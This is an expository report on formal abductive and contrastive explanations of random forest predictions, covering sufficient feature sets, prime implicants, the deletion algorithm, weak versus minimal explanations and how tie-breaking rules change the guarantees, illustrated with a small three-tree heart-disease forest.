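# Abductive explanations of random forest predictions: sufficient feature subsets, weak and strong variants, and contrastive explanations

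## What does a random forest do, and what would explain one of its predictions?

A random forest is a computer model that sorts inputs into classes, such as patients with and without heart disease. It consists of many decision trees. Each tree assigns the input to a class, and the forest returns the most common one. Forests are often accurate even on small samples with many variables, and people have used them for medical diagnosis, genomics, ecology and crime prediction.

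When a random forest classifies a patient as sick, it gives the doctor a count of the trees' votes but no reason for the classification. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about the patient that is enough to guarantee the forest's answer, whatever else may be true of the patient. (Abduction is inference from an observation to something that would account for it.) A contrastive explanation is a set of facts that could alter the answer if they changed. Both notions come from computer scientists who work on automated reasoning, which uses programs to settle questions about logical formulas. These researchers treat a trained forest as a mathematical function and try to prove things about it, whereas most other explanation methods rely on estimates.

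### Trees and their conditions

A classifier takes one value for each of a fixed list of features and outputs one of several possible classes. A feature may be a yes/no fact such as chest pain, a category such as blood type, or a number such as weight. The input being classified is called the instance.

A decision tree classifies an instance by a series of tests on its features, starting at the root. The result of each test determines which branch the instance follows, either to another test or to a leaf, whose class the tree outputs. Every instance follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf.

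For a numerical feature, the training algorithm picks a cut-off, say 75 for weight, and the test becomes the condition "weight above 75", which is either true or false of any patient. For a categorical feature, the condition is membership of a set, such as "blood type is A or B" (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026, *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*). The tree's output therefore depends only on which of these conditions are true. For example, a tree whose only cut-off for weight is 75 cannot use weight to distinguish a patient who weighs 60 from one who weighs 70.

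Forests usually test the same numeric feature at several cut-offs. If the cut-offs for weight are 75 and 90, they divide all weights into three intervals, and every tree treats two weights in the same interval the same way. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) can therefore handle a continuous feature as a categorical one with finitely many values.

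But conditions on the same feature are not independent. A weight above 90 is also above 75. *PyXAI* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues), a paper on the software library of that name, gives the example of age, where "at least 21" implies "at least 18". A program that varied these two conditions freely would consider people who are at least 21 and under 18. The library therefore lets the user state such links, which can shorten abductive explanations and keeps impossible changes out of contrastive ones.

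### How the forest votes

A single decision tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. As a remedy, Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, proposed growing many trees with some randomness and giving each tree one vote. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the original examples, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about a third of them. At each node, the training algorithm also chooses the test from a small random group of features.

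The gain in accuracy can be large. On a data set of letters with 26 classes, Breiman's forest misclassified 3.5 percent of the test examples, while its individual trees had an estimated error rate of 19.8 percent. The gap was wider on a simulated data set with ten classes and 1,000 yes/no features, where the average tree in one forest was wrong 60 percent of the time and the forest was wrong 2.8 percent of the time. Showing one of that forest's trees would be a poor way to explain its predictions, because the average tree usually disagrees with the forest.

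Breiman also derived an upper bound on a forest's error rate, ρ(1 − s²)/s². The strength of the trees, s, is the average margin by which their votes favour the right class over its nearest rival. The average correlation between trees, ρ, is roughly the extent to which they go wrong on the same examples. Breiman expected the bound to be loose, but it shows that a forest should combine decent trees that make different mistakes. This diversity also makes predictions harder to explain, because different trees will often reach the same class by different tests.

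With two classes, coded 1 and 0, and m trees, the voting rule fits on one line. The forest outputs 1 if

T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + Tₘ(x) > m/2,

and 0 otherwise, where Tᵢ(x) is the output of tree i on the instance x. Under this version of the rule an even split goes to class 0. Other authors treat ties differently. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, give a tie to whichever class comes first in a fixed order. For Ji and Darwiche a tied instance belongs to all the leading classes at once, so that a vote of 2, 2 and 1 among five trees puts it in two classes. With two classes and an odd number of trees the problem cannot arise.

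Some software averages the probabilities that the trees give to each class instead of counting votes. Forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, work this way, according to its documentation page *Ensembles*. The two rules can disagree. Suppose three trees put the probability of heart disease at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two of the three favour Yes, so a majority vote gives Yes, but the average is 0.40, so averaging gives No. (If every leaf holds training examples of only one class, the probabilities are all 0 or 1 and the two rules agree.) Izza and Marques-Silva changed the library's code for their experiments so that their forests voted as Breiman's did. A proof about a forest that votes may not hold for the same trees under averaging.

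### The heart-disease forest

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate their definitions with a forest small enough to check by hand. It has three trees and two classes, Yes and No, for whether a patient has heart disease. There are four features:

- x1: the patient has blocked arteries
- x2: the patient has good blood circulation
- x3: the patient has chest pain
- weight, which enters only through the condition w, "weight above 75"

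Tree 1 tests the arteries first. If they are clear, it outputs No, and if they are blocked, it outputs Yes only if the patient has chest pain. Tree 2 tests circulation first. If circulation is good, it outputs No, and otherwise it outputs Yes only if weight is above 75. Tree 3 also tests circulation first. If circulation is good, it outputs Yes only if the arteries are blocked, and otherwise it outputs Yes only if the patient has chest pain.

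Patient P has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70, written in feature order as (1, 0, 1, 70). Suppose patient Q is identical to P except for a weight of 80.

| Tree | Outputs Yes when | Patient P (1, 0, 1, 70) | Patient Q (1, 0, 1, 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 and x3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | not x2, and w | No | Yes |
| 3 | (x2 and x1) or (not x2 and x3) | Yes | Yes |
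| Forest | at least two trees output Yes | Yes, by 2 to 1 | Yes, by 3 to 0 |

Only Tree 2 tests weight, so only its vote differs between the two patients.

### From the path to the direct reason

If Tree 1 were the whole model, its answer for P would be easy to explain. P's path has two conditions, blocked arteries and chest pain, and any patient who meets both ends at the same leaf. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* calls this path the direct reason for the tree's answer. The path may include a condition that isn't needed to guarantee the answer, but it is quick to read if the tree is shallow.

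P follows three paths in the forest, and one of them, poor circulation and a weight of at most 75, ends at No. The path from a single tree that voted Yes is not enough, in general, to explain the forest's prediction either. In Tree 3, for example, P's path consists of poor circulation and chest pain. Another patient with both might have clear arteries and a weight of 70. Tree 3 would still vote Yes, but Trees 1 and 2 would vote No, so the forest would output No.

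Real forests are harder to interpret. One that Izza and Marques-Silva trained on heart-disease data with 13 features has 100 trees and 3,910 nodes, about 2,000 of them leaves, and each patient follows 100 paths, one per tree. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, make a similar count for boosted ensembles, a related kind of model that adds up the outputs of its trees. One small tree for predicting household income can be described in four sentences, while an ensemble of 500 trees, each up to six tests deep, takes 32,000 sentences to describe. They also recall that Breiman once gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In the 2001 paper Breiman had already called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go".

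Audemard and colleagues extend the direct reason to forests by collecting all the conditions on the paths that the instance followed through the trees that voted for the winning class. These conditions are enough to fix the prediction, because as long as they hold, each of those trees reaches the same leaf and the winning class keeps its majority. Computing the set takes little more than running the instance through the forest once.

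For P the winning trees are 1 and 3. Tree 1 contributes blocked arteries and chest pain, and Tree 3 contributes poor circulation and chest pain, so P's direct reason is {x1, x2, x3} at P's values. This correctly omits weight, but it includes circulation, which makes no difference to P's prediction. If P's circulation changed from poor to good while the blocked arteries and chest pain stayed the same, Tree 1 would still vote Yes because it never tests circulation. Tree 3 would take its other branch, which tests the arteries, and would also vote Yes because they are blocked. With P's blocked arteries and chest pain, the forest therefore outputs Yes by at least 2 to 1, whatever the circulation and weight.

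The redundancy arises because the direct reason includes the full path taken by each tree that voted for the predicted class, while the prediction requires only enough votes. A tree can reach the same class by another path, as Tree 3 does here. A tree could also change its vote without changing the prediction if the other trees still gave the class a majority.

All three trees vote Yes for Q, so Q's direct reason combines all three paths and contains every feature, including weight. Yet blocked arteries and chest pain are enough for Q too, by the same argument as for P. Oddly, the larger majority for Q produces a longer direct reason, simply because more trees contribute to it.

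The excess can be just as bad in practice. The *Direct Reason* page of PyXAI's documentation uses a forest of 100 trees trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. The forest tests 68 different conditions on 11 features. The direct reason for the example defendant contains 23 of those conditions, which together involve all 11 features, so a reader can't learn from it which features mattered. (The page describes the direct reason as joining the paths of all the trees. By that description, P's direct reason would also include weight, but the definition in Audemard and colleagues' paper uses only the trees that voted for the winning class.) Audemard and colleagues note that a direct reason may contain arbitrarily many more features than an explanation with no redundant features.

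### Two questions about a prediction

Ji and Darwiche distinguish two questions about a classifier's decision: why the instance got its class, and what would change that class. For P, the answer to the first is blocked arteries and chest pain together. One answer to the second is the arteries alone, because if they were clear, Tree 1 would switch to No, matching Tree 2, and the forest would output No by 2 to 1.

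The second question needs its own treatment because the same pair of facts is enough to fix the prediction for both patients, but clearing the arteries would reverse only P's. With clear arteries, Q would still get a Yes by 2 to 1, because Tree 2 votes Yes at a weight of 80 and Tree 3 votes Yes because of the chest pain.

We can't answer either question from feature importance scores. Breiman's own score, for example, measures how much a forest's error rate rises when we shuffle a single feature's values among the examples, so it rates that feature over a whole data set and not for P. Methods such as SHAP score the features of a single prediction, but we can't tell from a list of scores which features together would be enough to determine the forest's answer, or which changes would reverse it.

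## When is a subset of features enough to explain the prediction?

If blocked arteries and chest pain are enough for patient P's prediction, then every possible patient with both must get the same answer. To state this for any classifier, let v be the instance, with value vᵢ for feature i, and let f(x) be the class that the classifier gives to an input x. If f(v) = c, a set X of features is sufficient for the prediction when

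for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = c.

In words, any input that agrees with the instance on the features in X gets the same class, whatever its values for the other features.

The formula covers inputs that nobody has observed, so a data set can refute it but can't normally prove it. Whether it holds also depends on which values we allow each feature to take. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), which applies the same definition to neural networks, gives every feature a lower and an upper bound. A feature subset that is sufficient within narrow bounds may not be within wider ones.

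For the heart-disease forest, we can check sufficiency by listing votes. With blocked arteries and chest pain fixed, there are four cases:

| Circulation | Weight above 75 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No (patient P) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 2 to 1 |
| Poor | Yes (patient Q) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 3 to 0 |
| Good | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 2 to 1 |
| Good | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, 2 to 1 |

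The forest outputs Yes in every row, so {x1, x3} is sufficient for both patients. Neither feature is sufficient alone. All three trees output No for a patient with chest pain but clear arteries and good circulation, and for a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, no chest pain and a weight of 70.

An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature. The set {x1, x3} is therefore an AXp. The set of all four features is also sufficient, since only the instance itself matches all four values, but the doctor couldn't learn from it which facts mattered.

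P has no other AXp. As we saw, clearing P's arteries would by itself change the answer to No, so every sufficient set must include the arteries. If P had no chest pain, Trees 1 and 2 would both vote No, so every sufficient set must also include chest pain. These two features are enough together, so any larger sufficient set contains a feature we could remove.

### Implicants and prime implicants

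The same idea has an older form in logic. A literal is a yes/no condition or its negation, such as "chest pain" or "not good circulation", and a term is several literals joined by "and". A term is an implicant of a class if every input that satisfies it gets that class. An implicant is prime if dropping any literal would make it no longer an implicant. Quine and McCluskey used prime implicants in the 1950s to simplify logical formulas. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) applies the notion to classifiers with any number of classes by taking one class at a time.

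The heart-disease forest is small enough to write out as a formula. It outputs Yes when at least two trees do. Trees 1 and 3 both vote Yes exactly when x1 and x3 are true. Trees 2 and 3 both vote Yes exactly when x2 is false and x3 and w are true. Trees 1 and 2 agree on Yes only if all of these conditions hold, which adds no new case. The forest therefore outputs Yes exactly when

(x1 and x3) or (not x2 and x3 and w).

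These two terms are the only prime implicants of Yes. (Two terms can combine into a new one only if some literal in one is the negation of a literal in the other, and here there is no such pair.)

Prime implicants describe the classifier as a whole. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes an AXp as a prime implicant that is also true of the instance. The term "not x2 and x3 and w" is false of P, whose weight is 70, so P's only AXp is {x1, x3}. Both terms are true of Q, so Q has exactly two AXps, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3, w}. The votes confirm that {x2, x3, w} is sufficient, since Q gets Yes by 3 to 0 and would still get it by 2 to 1 with clear arteries.

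Read strictly, {x2, x3, w} fixes Q's weight at 80. But the forest only tests whether weight is above 75, so we can report that condition instead, which extends the guarantee to more patients. In the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) uses exact values for simplicity but notes that work on decision trees has also used sets of values.

This shortcut rarely works for large forests. Audemard and colleagues proved that the formula for a forest, written as a list of terms like the one above, can be too large to write down even when the forest is moderate in size. We therefore need a way to find an AXp without listing all the prime implicants.

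### Where the idea came from

Marques-Silva traces this line of research to two teams that worked independently. One was Shih, Choi and Darwiche, whose *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) covers classifiers that compute the probability of a class and compare it with a threshold. They converted each classifier into a decision diagram that gives the same answer on every input, and extracted prime implicants from the diagram. They called these prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations, and defined each as a minimal part of the instance that makes the remaining features irrelevant to the decision.

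One example is a classifier for university admissions with four yes/no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and a good grade average. An applicant with all four has three PI-explanations, each of which is enough for admission: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and the exam; and a first application, the exam and good grades.

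The other team, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, worked mainly on neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018). They objected that a converted classifier can be exponentially larger than the original. Their method keeps the model as a set of constraints and uses a general-purpose solver to explain one prediction at a time. It works for any model we can express in constraints the solver can handle.

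The word "abductive" comes from logic. An abduction problem has a background theory, a set of possible hypotheses and an observation. A solution is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, implies the observation. Here the theory is the model, the hypotheses are the instance's feature values and the observation is the prediction. Marques-Silva traces abductive reasoning to the philosopher C. S. Peirce, and its use in artificial intelligence to the early 1970s. Ignatiev and colleagues believed they were the first to apply it in explainable AI.

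The term "abductive explanation" can mislead, because abduction usually produces a guess. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever may be wrong. Here the hypotheses are known facts about the patient, so they are consistent with one another, and we only need to find which of them are enough for the prediction. We still search backwards from the prediction to the facts, as in abduction, but the prediction follows with certainty from the facts we find.

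In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons", partly to distinguish them from related notions such as the complete reason, which joins all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or". The complete reason is the whole formula above for Q and "x1 and x3" for P. They would say that a classifier decided "because of" certain facts only if those facts form the sole sufficient reason. By that standard, the forest outputs Yes for P because of blocked arteries and chest pain, but we can't say the same kind of thing about Q, who has more than one sufficient reason.

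### One idea under several names

PI-explanations, sufficient reasons and abductive explanations are the same thing, according to Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*. Unfortunately, not everyone uses the words this way:

| Source | Any sufficient set | Sufficient set with nothing to remove | Sufficient set with the fewest features |
|---|---|---|---|
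| Shih and colleagues | – | PI-explanation | shortest PI-explanation |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | explanation | subset-minimal explanation | cardinality-minimal explanation |
| Darwiche and Hirth | – | sufficient reason | – |
| Audemard and colleagues | abductive explanation | sufficient reason | minimal sufficient reason |
| Marques-Silva | weak AXp | AXp | smallest AXp |
| Marques-Silva and Ignatiev | weak AXp, or sufficient reason | AXp, or minimal reason | – |

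Papers define three terms differently. An "abductive explanation" may contain redundant features in Audemard and colleagues' paper but not in most others. A "sufficient reason" may contain them in Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's usage but not in Darwiche and Hirth's. "Minimal" sometimes means that removing any feature would make the set insufficient, and sometimes that no other explanation has fewer features. Shih and colleagues mix these two meanings. Their introduction calls a PI-explanation the "smallest" sufficient set of features, but their definition only requires that no feature can be removed, and the admissions applicant's three PI-explanations differ in length.

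The rest of this report uses Marques-Silva's terms. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and a smallest AXp is one with the fewest features.

### Deleting features one at a time

Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. Suppose X is sufficient and X′ contains X. Any input that agrees with the instance on X′ also agrees with it on X, so it gets class c, which makes X′ sufficient. So if a set is not sufficient, none of its subsets is either.

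This makes AXps much easier to recognise. As Marques-Silva points out, to check that a sufficient set of ten features is minimal, we only need to test the ten sets that we get by removing a single feature, not all 1,023 proper subsets. If none of those ten is sufficient, no smaller subset can be.

It also gives us a simple way to find an AXp. We start with all the features and try removing each in turn, putting it back if the remaining set is no longer sufficient. After one pass, the remaining set is an AXp. It is sufficient because we never accepted a removal that broke sufficiency. We can't remove any of the features we kept, because each was needed when we tried it and the set has only become smaller since then.

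Ignatiev and colleagues use this procedure, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* describes the same feature-by-feature test. Marques-Silva traces it to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and mentions a claim that it is implicit in nineteenth-century work. The procedure needs one sufficiency test per feature, but each test can require a lot of computation for a large forest.

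For patient Q, the order x1, x2, x3, w gives the following run:

| Feature we try to remove | Features still fixed | What the free features allow | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3, w | Trees 2 and 3 always vote Yes | Remove x1 |
| x2 | x3, w | With clear arteries and good circulation, all three trees vote No | Keep x2 |
| x3 | x2, w | With no chest pain, Trees 1 and 3 vote No | Keep x3 |
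| w | x2, x3 | With clear arteries and a weight of 70, Trees 1 and 2 vote No | Keep w |

The result is {x2, x3, w}. In the reverse order we get a different answer:

| Feature we try to remove | Features still fixed | What the free features allow | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | x1, x2, x3 | Trees 1 and 3 always vote Yes | Remove w |
| x3 | x1, x2 | With no chest pain, Trees 1 and 3 vote No | Keep x3 |
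| x2 | x1, x3 | Trees 1 and 3 always vote Yes | Remove x2 |
| x1 | x3 | With clear arteries and good circulation, all three trees vote No | Keep x1 |

This time the result is {x1, x3}, so an AXp is not always unique and does not always have the fewest possible features. The first run stopped at three features because removing any one of them would have broken the guarantee. To reach the smallest AXp, we would have had to bring back the arteries and drop circulation and weight. The procedure never restores a feature it has removed, and guaranteeing a smallest AXp takes a much harder search.

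The procedure can start from any sufficient set of features instead of the full set. For example, P's direct reason is {x1, x2, x3}. Starting from this set, the procedure keeps x1, removes x2 and keeps x3, which gives P's only AXp after three tests rather than four.

Real classifiers can allow far more explanations for a single prediction. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 PI-explanations. The two shortest each used nine votes, so even a smallest AXp can involve more than half the features. The number of AXps can also grow exponentially with the number of features. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct decision trees with 2r + 1 features and 6r + 3 nodes in which a single instance has at least 2ʳ AXps. With 21 features, that is more than a thousand AXps for one instance.

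### Redundant and indispensable features

A feature is redundant in a sufficient set if the set stays sufficient without it. Redundancy depends on what else is in the set. When we fix all four of Q's features, the arteries are redundant, because circulation, chest pain and weight are enough. In {x1, x3}, which contains only arteries and chest pain, the arteries are not redundant, because chest pain alone isn't enough.

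For the same reason, the procedure tests each feature against the set that remains after the earlier removals, rather than testing every feature against the full set and removing all the redundant ones together. In Q's full set, the arteries, circulation and weight are each redundant, but removing all three would leave only chest pain, which doesn't guarantee Yes.

Some features are redundant in every sufficient set that contains them. P's circulation and weight are examples, since neither belongs to P's only AXp. A doctor who wants to know what determined P's prediction can ignore both.

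A prediction can stay the same when a feature in one of its AXps changes, because each feature in an AXp is needed only for that particular set to be sufficient. The arteries are in one AXp for Q, but the forest would still output Yes if they were clear, since Q has another AXp that leaves them out. The same holds for all four of the admissions applicant's features. Each appears in some PI-explanation, but none appears in all three, so the applicant could lose any one of them and still get in.

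Darwiche and Hirth call a feature value necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason. Both of P's AXp features are necessary, while Q has only one necessary feature, chest pain. We can find the necessary features with one test per feature, without listing all the AXps, because a feature is in every AXp exactly when the other features together are not sufficient. If the others are sufficient, deleting features from them leads to an AXp without that feature. Otherwise, no set without it can be sufficient.

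For a yes/no feature, being necessary means that changing it alone will change the class. Without chest pain, for instance, Q would get No by 2 to 1. But changing two necessary features at once may leave the class unchanged. In an example from Darwiche and Hirth, a classifier outputs 1 when Z is true and X and Y are either both true or both false. If all three are true, each is necessary, so changing X alone turns the output to 0. Changing X and Y together leaves the output at 1, but the reason is now that X and Y are both false.

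## Do weak and strong abductive explanations both guarantee the prediction?

Both guarantee the prediction, if "strong" means an ordinary abductive explanation (AXp). A weak AXp is any set of features sufficient for the prediction, and "weak" means only that the set need not be minimal.

Patient P has four weak AXps: {x1, x3}, {x1, x2, x3}, {x1, x3, weight} and the full set of four features. Only {x1, x3} is an AXp, because the other three contain redundant features.

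Weak and strong abductive explanations both guarantee the prediction under published definitions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines both as sets of features that are "sufficient to ensure prediction k" if they stay unchanged. A strong explanation, or AXp, must also contain no smaller weak AXp. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) gives the same definitions, and its formula for a weak AXp is the formula for sufficiency in the previous section.

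### What minimality adds

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), a paper on models that classify the nodes of a network, splits the definition of an AXp into two clauses, (a) for sufficiency and (b) for minimality. A weak AXp only has to satisfy clause (a), so "weak" means that its definition has fewer requirements.

Dropping a redundant feature extends the guarantee to more inputs. If we record weight only as above 75 or not, the heart-disease forest can distinguish 16 kinds of patient. P's full set of features matches one of them, {x1, x2, x3} matches two, and {x1, x3} matches four, all of which get Yes. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call the inputs that match an explanation its coverage. When features can vary independently, removing one always increases the coverage.

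*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules* also describes clause (b) as identifying the inputs the model actually relies on. This claim is too strong for an instance with several AXps. A doctor who saw only {x1, x3} for patient Q might wrongly infer that Q's weight was irrelevant, although Q's other AXp includes it.

Authors differ on whether an AXp is itself a weak AXp. Under the usual definition it is, since it is sufficient. But Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, reserve "weak" for sufficient sets that are not minimal. In their usage, P has three weak AXps and one AXp, and any weak AXp contains at least one redundant feature, whereas under the usual definition a weak AXp may or may not be minimal.

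### "Strong" has no settled meaning

Authors who define a weak AXp usually call the minimal version just an AXp. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) contrasts "weak" with "plain". "Strong abductive explanation" is not a standard term, and it could reasonably mean at least three things: an AXp, a smallest AXp, or a set whose guarantee excludes ties.

The word "strong" can even suggest the wrong variant, because in logic one condition is stronger than another if it implies the other but not the reverse. "Blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain" is therefore a stronger condition than "blocked arteries and chest pain". By that standard, the weak AXp with the redundant feature is the stronger of the two. When a paper or software manual uses "strong", it helps to check the formula that defines it.

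A weak AXp has to preserve the prediction for all matching inputs. Other kinds of feature sets guarantee less. For example, a delta-sufficient set only has to preserve the prediction for a given fraction of the matching inputs.

### When the trees tie

The guarantee itself can vary in strength when two classes get the same number of votes.

To state the difference, let N_k(x) be the number of trees that vote for class k on input x. Suppose we fix the features in a set X at the instance's values, and let c be the predicted class. Two guarantees are possible:

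- **Outright guarantee:** for every input x that matches the instance on X, N_c(x) > N_k(x) for every other class k.
- **Tie-tolerant guarantee:** for every input x that matches the instance on X, N_c(x) ≥ N_k(x) for every other class k.

An outright guarantee means that class c always wins the vote, and a tie-tolerant guarantee means that no other class ever gets more votes than c. We chose these labels because the literature has no standard names for the distinction.

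Any set of features that guarantees the predicted class wins outright also guarantees that it wins or ties. The heart-disease forest has three trees and two classes, so its vote can't tie and the two guarantees are equivalent.

### A forest with two trees

A smaller forest shows the difference. It simplifies an example from *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022), where a forest diagnoses patients from their age and symptoms. The simplified version has two symptoms, A and B, and two classes, Pos and Neg. Tree 1 votes Pos if the patient has A or B. Tree 2 votes Pos if the patient has B. We want to explain the prediction for a patient who has both symptoms.

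| A | B | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Votes, Pos to Neg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Pos | Pos | 2 to 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Pos | Neg | 1 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Pos | Pos | 2 to 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Neg | Neg | 0 to 2 |

If we fix B = 1, Pos wins by 2 to 0 whether or not the patient has A, so the set {B} has an outright guarantee. If we fix only A = 1, Tree 1 votes Pos and Neg can't win, but Tree 2 votes Neg when B is absent, which produces a tie. The set {A} therefore has only a tie-tolerant guarantee. If we fix neither feature, Neg can win by 2 to 0, so the empty set has no guarantee.

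Is {A} an abductive explanation? The definition requires that every matching input get the class Pos, so the answer depends on what the forest does with the tie:

| What the forest does with a tie | Output for A = 1, B = 0 | AXps for the patient with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns no class | None | {B} |
| Assigns all leading classes | Pos and Neg | {A} and {B} |
| Gives the tie to Neg | Neg | {B} |
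| Gives the tie to Pos | Pos | {A} and {B} |

Potyka and colleagues let the forest return no class when the vote is tied. This output differs from Pos, so a feature subset that allows a tie is not sufficient for Pos, and every weak AXp in their sense guarantees the prediction. They note a weaker fact about A in their own forest, which is that if A is present, the output is either Pos or undecided.

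Ji and Darwiche put a tied instance in all the leading classes. They write one logical formula for each class, which is true of an input when that class "has no fewer votes" than any rival. A sufficient reason derived from such a formula therefore guarantees only that the class wins or ties for the most votes. With two classes and eight trees, for example, four votes are enough to put an input in a class, even if the other class also has four.

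The rule for ties can also change whether a set is minimal. Suppose Tree 1 tested only A instead of A or B. For the patient with both symptoms, guaranteeing an outright win for Pos would then require both features, because leaving out either one could produce a tie. But either feature alone would rule out a win for Neg. So {A, B} would be an AXp if ties didn't count as Pos, but only a weak AXp if they did, because one of the features would be redundant. In general, every set that guarantees an outright win contains a minimal set that guarantees at least a tie, and this minimal set may be smaller.

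### How a tie-breaking rule changes the guarantee

Izza and Marques-Silva break ties alphabetically. Neg comes before Pos, so the tie in the two-tree forest goes to Neg and {A} is not sufficient. If ties went to Pos instead, {A} would guarantee that the forest outputs Pos, because Pos would always get at least as many votes as Neg.

Their method looks for a counterexample, meaning an input that matches the instance on the chosen features but gets another class. With M trees and predicted class c, a rival class k takes the prediction away from c if

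N_k(x) + (M − N_c(x)) ≥ M, when k comes before c in the order,

N_k(x) + (M − N_c(x)) ≥ M + 1, when k comes after c.

The term in brackets is the number of trees that don't vote for c. Subtracting M from both sides turns the first condition into N_k(x) ≥ N_c(x), so an earlier rival needs only a tie. A later rival has to get at least one vote more than c. (In the paper, Izza and Marques-Silva introduce both conditions with a strict inequality between the votes, but for an earlier rival only "at least as many" agrees with the sum and with their rule for ties.)

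We can check this on the input A = 1, B = 0, where each class gets one of the two votes. The sum is 1 + (2 − 1) = 2. If Neg comes first in the order, the threshold is 2, so the input is a counterexample to {A}. If Pos comes first, the threshold is 3, so it is not.

With more than two classes, this rule mixes strict and non-strict guarantees. Suppose the classes are Flu, Measles and Mumps, and the forest predicts Measles. A sufficient set must ensure that Measles always gets more votes than Flu and at least as many as Mumps.

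Renaming the classes can change an explanation, even if the trees and the patient stay the same. If we called the two classes Ill and Well instead of Pos and Neg, alphabetical order would give ties to Ill, and {A} would become an AXp. In a medical setting, someone should choose the rule for ties deliberately, and the explanation should include it. A doctor who reads that symptom A guarantees Pos would probably want to know that half the trees might disagree.

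The rules also differ on how to explain a tied instance, such as a patient with A but not B. Under Potyka and colleagues' rule, this patient has no weak AXp for either class, because the patient's features don't lead to a class. Under Ji and Darwiche's rule, the patient belongs to both classes and has a reason for each. The presence of A ensures that Pos is never beaten, and the absence of B ensures that Neg is never beaten. If ties instead go to Neg, the forest predicts Neg and the only AXp is the absence of B.

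### Why an odd number of trees is not always enough

With two classes, a tie is an even split, which can't happen with an odd number of trees. If a forest has an even number, training one more tree makes the outright and tie-tolerant guarantees identical. Even numbers are common in practice. For example, Izza and Marques-Silva used 100 trees in each forest in their experiments, so a vote between two classes could split 50 to 50.

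With three classes, an odd number of trees can still tie, because the remaining votes can go to the third class, as in the earlier split of 2, 2 and 1. Potyka and colleagues conclude that there is no simple workaround for more than two classes.

Finding out whether a particular forest can tie is also hard. Potyka and colleagues proved that the question is NP-complete even if every feature is binary and no tree has more than four leaves, so no known algorithm answers it quickly for every such forest. Counting the tied inputs is even harder.

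Potyka and colleagues trained a random forest on the Iris data set, which contains measurements of three species of flower. The forest's cut-offs divide the possible measurements into boxes, and all flowers in the same box get the same votes. To estimate how often ties occur, the researchers sampled boxes at random. They estimated that about 98 percent had a clear winner and about 2 percent had a tie. This estimate counts every box equally, however few real flowers fall into it, so we can't read the 2 percent as the share of flowers that the forest fails to classify.

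Having more than two classes causes a second difficulty. With two classes, the number of votes for one class determines the winner, but with three it doesn't always. Ji and Darwiche give an example with ten trees in which a class with four votes wins if the other two get three each, but loses if they get one and five.

The direct reason fixes the votes of all the trees that voted for the winning class. If that class won with four votes out of ten, the other six trees can vote differently on another input that matches the direct reason, and five of them might vote for the same rival class. So with more than two classes, the direct reason is certain to be sufficient only when the winning class had more than half the votes.

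The same distinction applies to forests that don't count votes equally. In Izza and colleagues' general model of tree ensembles, each leaf has a class and a weight, and the ensemble picks the class with the largest total weight. An ordinary majority vote is the special case where every weight is 1. To define the two guarantees for weighted forests, we replace the vote counts N_c(x) and N_k(x) with total weights. With two classes, an odd number of trees then no longer rules out ties. For example, two trees with weight 0.4 each can tie with one tree with weight 0.8.

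### When some inputs are impossible

So far, a guarantee has had to hold for every combination of feature values, but we might instead exclude combinations that can't occur. In the two-tree forest, the only input that produces a tie is a patient with A but not B. If A never occurs without B, fixing A guarantees that Pos wins outright.

Cooper and Amgoud study such constraints for classifiers in general. They describe earlier work that defines a weak AXp under constraints as a set that preserves the prediction for every possible matching input, and an AXp under constraints as a minimal such set. They prove that every ordinary AXp contains an AXp under constraints. But the guarantee can fail if the constraints are wrong. If there were a patient with A but not B, the two trees would tie.

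Excluding inputs can also produce explanations that satisfy the definition but reveal little about the model. For example, Tree 2 tests only B. If A never occurs without B, the presence of A guarantees that Tree 2 votes Pos, so {A} is a minimal explanation of that vote even though Tree 2 never tests A. Such explanations, which Cooper and Amgoud call superfluous, reflect a link between the features rather than how the classifier works.

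### The variants side by side

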